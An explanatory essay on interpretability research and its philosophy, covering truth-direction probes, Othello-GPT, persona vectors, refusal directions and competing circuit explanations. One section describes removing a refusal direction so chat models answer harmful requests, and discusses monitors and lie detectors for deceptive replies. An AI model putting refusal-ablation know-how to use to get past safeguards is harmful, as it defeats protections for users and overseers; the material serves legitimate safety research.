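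Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions instead of one. They approximated a statement's activity in a middle layer as

$$a \approx \mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activity for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a truth direction that reverses when the statement is negated.

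| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | $t_G+t_P$ |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | $-t_G-t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | $t_G-t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | $-t_G+t_P$ |

A probe that sees only the first two kinds of statement learns roughly the direction $t_G+t_P$. We can work out its score on a negated statement by multiplying the two directions together:

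$$\tau(t_G-t_P)\cdot(t_G+t_P)=\tau\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe classifies negated statements correctly. If the two are equally long, its accuracy on them is no better than chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it gets them systematically wrong.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a pattern like this across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. Around that depth, probes trained on ordinary statements ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each direction accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, $t_G$ was dominant and the probes worked well on negated statements. Poulis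 and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture probably describes a stage in the model's processing, not how models represent truth in general.

The name of the second direction is also a choice. The product $\tau p$ is +1 exactly when the statement would be true without the word "not". We could therefore describe $t_P$ as tracking whether the city and the country match, which has nothing to do with negation and is much less like a belief about the whole sentence. Bürger and colleagues note that one direction for ordinary statements and another for negated ones would span the same plane. They preferred $t_G$ and $t_P$ because of how the network behaves on comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", where true and false statements separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$.

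How researchers compute a direction also matters. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared two methods in a 1.5-billion-parameter model using AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one (guessing gives 0.5). A direction computed without training a classifier scored 0.938, and a linear probe fitted to the labels scored 0.989, so the simpler direction missed some of the available information.

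### Can the truth direction catch a lie?

Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector from $t_G$ and tested it on a model's replies in role-playing scenarios. In one, an estate agent who badly needs a sale tells a buyer that a house with termites has no bug problem. The detector correctly classified 95% of the replies that were clearly lies or clearly truthful, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear classifier. Slides for *Truth is Universal* give the detector's figure as 93.8%.

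This is good evidence that the direction carries over to situations unlike its training sentences. But the training labels recorded whether statements were true, not whether the model believed them. They can be treated as labels of belief only on subjects where researchers can assume the model knows the facts. The test was also small, with 104 clear replies that one researcher had sorted by hand.

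Probes transfer less well to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, close to guessing. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activity contained information about whether the sentences were true, but in a different direction. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this counts against uniformity.

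Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one in many layers, although differently worded questions gave directions similar to each other. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 paper that Poulis and colleagues build on, suggests that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the probe. If so, more capable models may have more consistent directions.

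### Believing or merely accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that existing probing methods can't show whether a language model believes a statement or merely accepts it. Philosophers use "accept" to mean treating a statement as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, an electrician may treat a wire as live without believing that it is.

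A statement that someone accepts without believing it can still be true, fit together with other accepted statements, apply across subjects and influence what the person does. An internal state could therefore meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. According to Friedman and Duede, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. The electrician would stop treating the wire as live if offered a large enough bet that it was dead, but a belief shouldn't depend on the size of the bet.

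So the same direction in a model could count as a belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's theory and remain undecided under Friedman and Duede's. The answer might change again under a third theory. Some philosophers think that a person's beliefs come in fragments, with different fragments guiding behaviour in different contexts. On that view, a state that varies with context could still be a belief.

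The effect of "Is the following correct?" doesn't establish acceptance, even though the direction changed with the context. Poulis and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt but not the consequences of a wrong answer, and the same verdict may simply have been stored along a different direction. To test for acceptance, a researcher would have to keep the evidence fixed, make a wrong answer more harmful, and see whether the model's verdict changed. Friedman and Duede think that designing suitable data for this would be a research project in itself, and they want researchers to study behaviour in many settings alongside the internal measurements.

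In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from rival theories of representation, including carrying information, causing behaviour and having a structure that mirrors the thing represented. If they are right, the claim that models represent the world doesn't depend much on which of these theories we choose. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have these inconclusive.

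### Black and white, or mine and yours

The clearest case of a description changing the result comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. It learned to predict legal moves. As Yetman notes, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time after training on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, so it can't simply have memorised the games.

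The researchers tried to decode the board from the model's activity, labelling each square black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this well, but linear ones did it badly. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, and linear probes then worked too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the two sets of labels layer by layer.

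| Labels for the linear probe | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 75.7% | 75.7% | 74.9% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 90.8% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

On average over a whole game, a little under half the squares are empty. A probe that identified the empty squares and assigned colours at random to the rest would score about 73%, so the linear probe had apparently learned almost nothing about colour.

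The labels matter because a linear probe can add numbers but can't multiply them. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then the product of the two numbers is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour even if the activity contains both numbers. A non-linear probe can, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that such a probe's error rate with black and white labels fell as low as 1.7% in the deeper layers.

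Friedman and Duede think the case shows how easily researchers can project their own concepts onto a network. People see black and white on an Othello board, so researchers tried those labels first. The model's representation of the board seemed non-linear only because of those labels.

There is a case for calling the second description discovered, although somebody had to think of it and no experiment produced it automatically. Once researchers had both descriptions, they used the same kind of probe for each, and the network's activity fitted the second far better. The result could have gone the other way. It also makes sense given the rules, because which moves are legal depends on whose discs are whose, not on their colours.

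Interventions also support the second description. The 2023 experiment added a direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the model's activity, and the model then predicted moves legal on the altered board. On a single turn, changing a disc from mine to yours is the same as changing its colour, so only results from several turns can distinguish the two descriptions. Adding a direction for "mine" should produce a black disc when black is to move and a white disc when white is to move, while adding a direction for "black" should produce a black disc every time.

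The experiments found that Othello-GPT stores ownership in a form that a linear probe can read. They don't show that it lacks information about colour, since ownership and whose turn it is together determine the colour. The description in terms of ownership may also be revised. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a collection of separate probes ignores the distinction between squares and colours. It looks for structure that the directions share, with squares and colours combined much as fillers and roles are in the equations for "cats chase dogs". This approach keeps the labels "mine" and "yours" but divides the network's representation into different parts.

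### From a written trait to a vector

Some researchers look for character traits instead of beliefs. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic and its collaborators, describes an automated way to turn a trait's name and a short description into a direction:

1. A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, questions that might reveal it, and a guide for scoring the answers.
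2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another language model scores the answers with the guide, and the procedure keeps those that follow the instructions.
4. The researchers subtract the average activity during the answers without the trait from the average during the answers with it.

In symbols, the persona vector is

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

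The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a trait's vector to a model's activity strengthened that trait. The activity just before an answer also predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83.

The description influences both sides of that correlation, because it determines which answers go into the vector and how the scoring model judges new ones. Suppose the description of sycophancy led the scorer to count ordinary politeness as sycophancy. The vector and the scores would then both partly track politeness, which would help the vector predict the scores. A high correlation therefore shows that the vector tracks the trait *as described*. Testing whether the description captures what people mean by sycophancy would require judges who haven't read it.

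### Is refusal one direction?

Refusal seems easier to define, because anyone can see whether a chatbot has declined a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), subtracted a model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They scaled the result to length 1, called it $r$, and removed it from the model's activity $x$ everywhere:

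$$x'=x-(r\cdot x)\,r$$

Removing the direction made 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, much more willing to answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

That shows the direction is important to refusal, but not that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by how well they controlled refusal instead of subtracting averages. They found regions of directions that controlled it, and several directions whose effects were largely independent of one another. The two papers are compatible, because refusal may depend on several signals adding up to a threshold. Removing one signal could then be enough to prevent refusal, just as removing a few of the twelve neurons in the earlier example could stop the answer from changing.

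It is also unclear what the original direction represents, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones in two ways: they are harmful, and the model usually refuses them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used exceptions, such as harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They found one direction that tracked whether the request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model would refuse. Strengthening the first made a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while strengthening the second made it refuse without changing whether it treated the request as harmful.

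The difference matters for safety because tricking a model into answering a dangerous question may weaken its tendency to refuse while it still represents the question as harmful. A monitor based on the refusal direction would miss this, but one based on the harmfulness direction might catch it. Researchers who defined the capacity only as "refusing harmful requests" would have had no reason to look for two directions.

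### Can a description turn out to be wrong?

Subtracting two averages always gives a direction, however the examples are labeled. We would get one even if we sorted a model's answers by whether their third word began with a vowel. So building a direction from a description is no evidence that the description is accurate. The evidence has to come from the direction's predictions, which can be poor.

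Several of these directions failed in some cases. Probes for truth that were nearly perfect on ordinary statements got negated ones backwards in early layers, although the researchers had labelled every training sentence correctly. Linear probes for black and white failed in every layer of Othello-GPT. For some arithmetic statements with three operations, even a probe trained on the same kind of statement scored only 0.59. The persona vectors' predictive success came mostly from distinguishing prompts that encouraged a trait from prompts that discouraged it. Among prompts of the same kind, the correlations were weaker, so the vectors may miss subtler changes in behaviour.

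These failures count against the idea that researchers get back whatever concept they put in. But even when a label succeeds, a different concept may predict the same results. A vector built for sycophancy might track agreeing with users or giving them what they want. On most questions, both lead to the same response. They lead to different responses when a user presents a bad plan and asks for harsh criticism, because agreeing with the user would mean praising the plan, while giving them what they want would mean attacking it.

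## In what sense could components be real if analyses differ?

Suppose a vector predicts a model's behaviour equally well whether we label it "agreeing with users" or "giving users what they want". We could say that one label is right, even if nobody can yet tell which. We could also say that the right label depends on what we are trying to explain, that both labels describe something real, or that the question doesn't matter as long as the vector is useful. Philosophers have defended versions of all four answers, for brains and beliefs as well as neural networks. Some of their disagreements are about facts, and others are only about what "real" means.

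### Explanations inside the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends realism, the view that a network contains something for an explanation to get right. Its Explanatory View Hypothesis is that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. A network's "ur-explanation" is the ideal version of such an explanation, stated in terms of the structures the network has learned.

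On this view, an explanation must predict a network's intermediate states as well as its outputs. If a network multiplies by repeated addition, a table of its answers would match its outputs, but a faithful explanation would also have to predict the running total in each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this standard explanatory faithfulness.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts one for scientific realism. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle if it worked so well when relativity was not even close to true. Likewise, a network that makes good predictions about new data has probably learned something about the world's structure. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation correctly predicts the activity in every layer, and interventions confirm that the activity represents what the researcher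 claims, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the network to work in some other way.

The argument's strength depends on how surprising the success is. With a flexible enough alignment map, researchers can make an algorithm fit even an untrained network, so a good fit found that way isn't surprising. An explanation is much less likely to predict every layer by luck, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some published explanations don't predict every layer.

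They also conclude that ur-explanations are unique, which doesn't follow. An explanation's success may show that it is roughly true without showing that no other explanation is. Every run of a network does have one complete record, which lists each multiplication and addition, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this record is too long to explain much. A useful explanation has to leave things out, and they accept that what it should leave out depends on people's existing concepts and goals. Someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to steer the model roughly. A realist could reply that two summaries of a book can differ even though there is only one book. That seems right, but in this comparison the one book is the record of the computation, and the list of components is part of a summary.

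The way researchers find components gives realism better support. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a capacity into pieces, assigning those pieces to parts of the network, and checking the result in several independent ways. Their main example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons in it that seemed to detect curves, and checked how they responded to natural images. The neurons might have been detecting a few particular curved objects, so the researchers tried artificial curves, and found that fill and colour made no difference. They traced the connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 weights, and described the algorithm in a few sentences. Finally, they built a curve detector by setting its weights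 by hand to carry out that algorithm, and it responded much like the original.

Any of these tests could have failed, and their agreement would be hard to explain if nothing in the network detected curves. The hand-built version shows that the algorithm can produce the responses. Since the researchers worked out that algorithm from the original network's weights, the original probably uses it too. But Kästner and Crook don't claim that curve detectors are among the network's only true parts. They look for "epistemically relevant elements", meaning robust patterns that matter to somebody's goals, so people with other goals could find other parts.

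### A mechanism for what?

Lee and Dewhurst note that many standard definitions describe mechanisms only as mechanisms for producing some phenomenon. Craver (2013), in *Functions and Mechanisms*, takes this to mean that mechanisms depend partly on the observer, a view called perspectivalism. One of Craver's examples is the NMDA receptor, a channel in the membrane of a nerve cell. It lets calcium in when it receives a chemical signal from another cell while its own cell is electrically active. Someone who studies spatial memory will treat the receptor as part of the process that strengthens connections between cells. Researchers who study its role in addiction, chronic pain or Huntington's disease will each include different surrounding parts. The investigator's choice of which activity of the whole to explain determines which of countless causal interactions belong to the mechanism.

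The investigator can still be wrong. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, describe how the ancient physician Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, and so took its central wall for a filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump and picked out its muscles instead. Each man's view of the heart's function affected which parts he looked for, but the wall isn't a filter, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Craver similarly holds that only some perspectives fit the causal structure. For a part to belong to a mechanism, changing either the part or the mechanism's behaviour should change the other.

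Dewhurst and Isaac argue that perspectivalism has more serious consequences than Craver acknowledges. Craver also thinks that mechanisms really come in levels, with smaller mechanisms inside the parts of larger ones, and that parts interact causally only with others on their own level. But if an observer's interests determine which parts and interactions belong to a mechanism, they also determine the levels. Their example from neuroscience is ephaptic coupling, in which nerve cells influence one another through electric fields. Its mechanism cuts across the levels of the more familiar mechanism of synaptic signaling.

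Craver could answer by giving up the levels and keeping the causal facts. Interpretability researchers would lose little, since they don't need tidy levels to predict what will happen when they remove a head. But Dewhurst and Isaac warn that if *any* set of interacting things counts as a mechanism, calling something one explains hardly anything. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo argues that perspectivalism about computation faces a similar dilemma, because its versions either collapse into views that don't depend on perspective or give an implausible account of computing.

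The philosophers Colin Klein, Joseph McCaffrey and Daniel Burnston defend contextualism about the brain, the view that a brain part can have different functions in different contexts. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, objects that contextualists have no satisfying account of how a part gets its function in a given context, other than that somebody stipulates it.

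An experiment on mice shows why this is a problem. Researchers identified cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that were active while the mice were in one place. They then switched those cells on while giving the mice electric shocks somewhere else. When the mice returned to the first place, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. Two of them, storing the memory and working like an index to a memory stored in the cortex, are incompatible, and adding "in this context" doesn't settle which one the cells perform.

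Mace recommends changing the experiment to rule out candidates. For example, another team switched the dentate gyrus off at different times and found that mice needed it to form a fearful memory, but not to recall that memory in the place where they had learned it. When the researchers added a similar but harmless place, mice without a working dentate gyrus confused the two. This suggests that the dentate gyrus has a narrower role in recall, which is to tell similar places apart.

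One of the obstacles Mace describes is much smaller in a neural network, because researchers can change one part while holding all the others fixed. But they still have to think of the candidate functions.

### Two real patterns in the same data

Dennett (1991) proposes in *Real Patterns* that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every detail, even if no one has thought of that description.

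If a component is either on or off for each of 1,000 words, a plain list of its states takes 1,000 bits, one per word. A rule with exceptions can be shorter. Suppose the component is on for people's names and off for everything else, with 30 exceptions. If the rule and the number of exceptions take 50 bits to state, and the position of each exception takes 10 bits (enough to distinguish 1,024 positions), the description takes 350 bits. The rule "on for capitalised words" might give an equally short description, with 30 different exceptions.

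| Description | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| List every value | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
| On for names, with 30 exceptions | 50 + 30 × 10 | 350 |
| On for capitalised words, with 30 other exceptions | 50 + 30 × 10 | 350 |
| On for every second word, with 500 exceptions | 50 + 500 × 10 | 5,050 |
| Both good rules, plus the value wherever they disagree | 50 + 50 + 60 × 1 | 160 |

Names and capitals are both real patterns by this test, and "every second word" isn't. These two rules disagree about 60 words, such as "London", and the component follows each rule for half of them. Using both rules gives a shorter description, but for the disputed words it only lists the values and doesn't explain them.

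Dennett imagines two people who get rich by betting on different patterns in the same data. Each treats as noise some of what the other counts as pattern, and each wins some of the bets they disagree on. If there is no regularity in which of them wins those bets, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

The test also helps with components that the network's code doesn't compute separately, such as directions. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, each cell of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. The rule covers only single cells, which never move, but certain groups of five "on" cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Gliders are real by Dennett's standard because someone who tracks them can often predict what will happen without calculating every cell.

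The first rule takes 50 bits to describe only if the reader already knows what a name is. Someone without the concept would need a longer description, so the number of bits depends partly on the reader. This dependence matters less as the data grow, because we have to explain the concept only once.

A more serious worry is that two algorithms can give the same answers and so shorten a list of those answers equally well. Dennett accepts something like this. If one process prints stripes and then adds noise, and another sharpens blurry bands, it can be reasonable to call both results "stripes" and ignore the difference. Interpretability researchers usually can't ignore it, because they want to know which process the network uses. But they could apply the same test to a record that also includes the network's internal activity and the results of interventions. An algorithm that the network doesn't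 follow should then need more exceptions.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stronger test, based on how difficult it is to interpret the system as having the pattern. Under this test, if the pattern is really there, a short program can compute the interpretation. That would count against an alignment map that has to store a separate entry for every input.

### Does it matter which account is true?

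Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether researchers should look for a single correct way to divide a network. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models that divide the same system differently, each suited to a different aim. In their pragmatic version of this view, we should judge a set of components by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

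Williams and colleagues' best argument is that assuming a network has one true list of features can lead researchers to work on a problem that doesn't exist. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide a model's features differently, and researchers often treat this as a failure to find the true list, which is a mistake if there is no such list. Biologists study both cells and ecosystems without asking which is the correct level, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to think that one level of a network is more real than the others.

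But why is one account more useful than another? Dennett put this question to the philosopher Richard Rorty, using the example of a sailor off the coast of Maine. A nautical chart of Maine works better there than a road map of Kansas because it shows where the hazards are. Accounts of networks seem to be useful for the same kind of reason. CLIP, which matches images with text, mistook an apple for a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests couldn't have predicted this, but it made sense once researchers found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words. The researchers' account was useful because it was right about what those neurons respond to.

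A pragmatist can agree that a chart has to be accurate and still deny that there is one best chart, because a sailor and a diver might need different charts of the same coast. This is a good reply when two accounts describe different things, but not when they disagree about the same thing, as when two charts put the same rock in different places.

### Two circuits for one task

The two circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small share almost no connections, yet each produced the right name on its own. The four views lead to different conclusions about these circuits.

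For a realist like Ayonrinde or Jaburi, the two circuits can't both be the complete explanation of how the intact model outputs "Mary". Researchers can find out more by comparing each circuit's activity with the full model's, layer by layer. A circuit that matches only the final answer may be an artefact of the search. If both circuits match throughout, they are probably parts of one larger explanation.

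A perspectivalist can't reconcile the two circuits by saying that they answer different questions, because both are supposed to explain the same capacity. To accept both, a perspectivalist would have to distinguish what a small part of the model can do with the rest switched off from what the whole model normally does. Each circuit explains a case of the first, but explaining the second requires evidence from the intact model.

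By a rough calculation, it takes about 7,200 bits to specify which 1,158 of some 32,500 connections belong to one of the circuits. The rule "choose the name that appears only once" predicts the same answers in far fewer bits, so both circuits are poor descriptions of the model's answers. On Dennett's view, they would be real patterns in how the model works only if they shortened a description of its internal activity or of how it responds to interventions. If both did, both would be real, even though they have so little in common.

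A pragmatist would judge the circuits by what they can be used for. Someone who wanted to stop the model from reliably naming Mary could remove either one, provided that this didn't damage too much else. Neither circuit is obviously good enough for a monitor, which has to cover every route to the answer.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

No one who holds these views disputes what happens when someone removes a head or patches a connection. Much of the remaining disagreement is about words. Craver, Ayonrinde and Jaburi all let the investigator choose what to explain, and think that causal structure determines whether the explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call features real, while Craver says that functions come from the observer, but no experiment on a network would show which of them is using the right word. Dennett declined to say whether his own position was a kind of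 realism, saying that "the view itself is clearer than either of the labels".

They do disagree about whether stricter tests would eventually eliminate the rival explanations. If a network has a unique ur-explanation, they should, until the remaining explanations differ only in wording or level of detail. Dennett thinks that in some cases two conflicting descriptions could continue to do equally well. The answer depends on facts about the networks and may vary from one network or capacity to another.

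Each view also has results that would embarrass it, and researchers have already found some that come close.

| View | What would embarrass it | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Incompatible explanations keep matching every layer, however strict the tests | Several formulas for XOR passed every swap test in a tiny network |
| Perspectivalism | Researchers find the same parts whatever capacity they study | Removing another task's heads and MLPs did almost as much harm as removing a task's own |
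| Real patterns | Descriptions that compress the data well don't help to predict interventions | Features from random networks got explanation scores like those from trained ones |
| Pragmatism | Equally useful accounts come apart in new situations, and the one closer to the network's workings wins | Alignment maps fitted trained and untrained models equally well until the names changed |

None of these results is decisive. The XOR tests compared outputs after a swap, not the activity in every layer, so a realist can ask for a stricter test. Circuits made of neurons did differ between tasks, as perspectivalists would expect. The study of random networks scored descriptions of when features were active, but didn't test what the features did. Pragmatism is the hardest to refute, because its defenders can count success in new situations as part of being useful. But that doesn't help a researcher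 decide which of two accounts to rely on in new situations when both have worked equally well so far.

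## How could dependence on the analyst's theory be tested?

If a list of components depends on the analyst's theory, researchers who start from different theories should report different components even when they study the same network in the same way. Interpretability researchers have twice come close to running this test by accident, when several teams gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of small network.

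### Three explanations of a network that combines shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same result as some single shuffle. In the first case, a network receives two shuffles and has to output the equivalent single shuffle. Mathematicians call the 120 shuffles a group, and combining them group multiplication. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

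Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers. It's possible to choose the matrices so that multiplying those for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. The simplest choice is a single number, +1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Two odd shuffles make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. These signs can't identify a shuffle, but certain 4-by-4 matrices can. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for shuffle $a$, the network would score each possible answer $c$ by

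$$\text{score}(c)=\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. When $c$ is the right answer, the product is the matrix for leaving the cards alone. That matrix has 1s all along its diagonal, which gives the highest possible score.

In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, this formula accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, using only the signs and one set of 4-by-4 matrices. Of the 128 neurons, 119 responded to the 4-by-4 matrices, seven responded to the signs and two were never active. The researchers could also recover the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the neurons' activity, and when they removed it, the network did worse than guessing.

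Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether the fifth card ends up on top. It adds one number for each shuffle:

| Place | 1 (top) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first shuffle moves the fifth card here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
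| The second shuffle moves the card from here to the top | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 4 and the second moves the card in place 4 to the top, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. The total is 0 only when the two places match, so any other total means the fifth card isn't on top. ReLU turns negative totals into 0, but another neuron with the signs reversed can detect those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each card and final place, are enough to identify the shuffle. The shuffles that put the fifth card on top form a coset, and Stander and colleagues found neurons that tracked other kinds of coset too.

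Across 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six items, more than 99% of the neurons fitted cosets to some degree, and most fitted almost perfectly. The theory also leads to an unusual prediction that, if only the difference between zero and non-zero totals matters, the network should still work when ReLU is replaced by a function that makes negative totals positive. The network did still work, and its error fell, even though it had never been trained with that function.

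Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons multiplied matrices, except for the signs. They also showed that a network that counts the cosets two shuffles share will produce scores that correlate with the matrix formula. So the outputs that supported the matrix theory could have come from counting cosets.

### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that connects the two theories. We can represent the five cards as five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. The 4-by-4 matrix for a shuffle then rearranges the arrows in the same way that the shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron that tracks one arrow will therefore fit both the matrices and the cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one of the two shuffles has this structure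 if and only if it has both properties the earlier teams had noticed.

Their account also describes how the neurons work together, with at least one neuron for every pair of arrows. This explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one set of 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The first set permutes at least five arrows, so it needs at least 25 neurons, while the second permutes at least ten and needs at least 100.

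Wu and colleagues compared explanations by how much of a network's accuracy they could prove from each one without trying every input. They used each explanation to build an idealised network and calculated how far the right answer's score led the others. Then they calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that limit, the real network must get the input right.

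| Method, averaged over 100 networks | Accuracy it could guarantee |
|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% |
| Coset account | 0% |
| Combined account | 50.4% |

The combined account's proofs took about a third as long as trying every input. The average accuracy they guaranteed combines nearly 100% for about half the networks with nothing for the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks lacked part of the proposed structure.

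A guarantee of 0% doesn't mean that the coset account is wrong, because the account leaves some weights unspecified and the proof must cover the worst case for them. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues, who proposed one of the two explanations, wrote the proofs for both. Still, the proofs revealed gaps that interventions had missed. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account couldn't explain, the results went in the same direction as the original ones.

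*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) provides some independent support for the combined account. It constructs networks for a longer version of the task and reports that a property of its construction is essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim. On the current evidence, the two earlier teams each noticed something true about the neurons, but at least one was wrong about what the neurons do with it.

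### Clocks, pizzas and rectangles

The other case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with a 113-hour clock. They concluded that the transformer places each number at an angle on several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently, and adds the angles. A formula based on five circles explained 95% of the variation in the outputs.

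Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks with fixed attention seemed to do something else. Instead of adding the angles, they averaged the two points, which usually lands inside the circle. The two procedures, which they named Clock and Pizza, score an answer $c$ differently:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad\text{Pizza: }\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

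Here $w$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock, 3 and 9 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average is the same even though the sums are 12 and 10. A network using this procedure therefore needs more than one circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%.

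Neither team explained how the MLP layer carried out its part. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed that in Pizza networks it approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The angle $\phi$ differs from neuron to neuron, and $k$ corresponds to $w$. The formula predicts that the angle in a neuron's output weights is twice the angle in its input weights, and this held almost exactly. This account is compatible with the Pizza account and fills in a step it left out.

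In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later described both procedures as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and together the groups leave only one. Similarly, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

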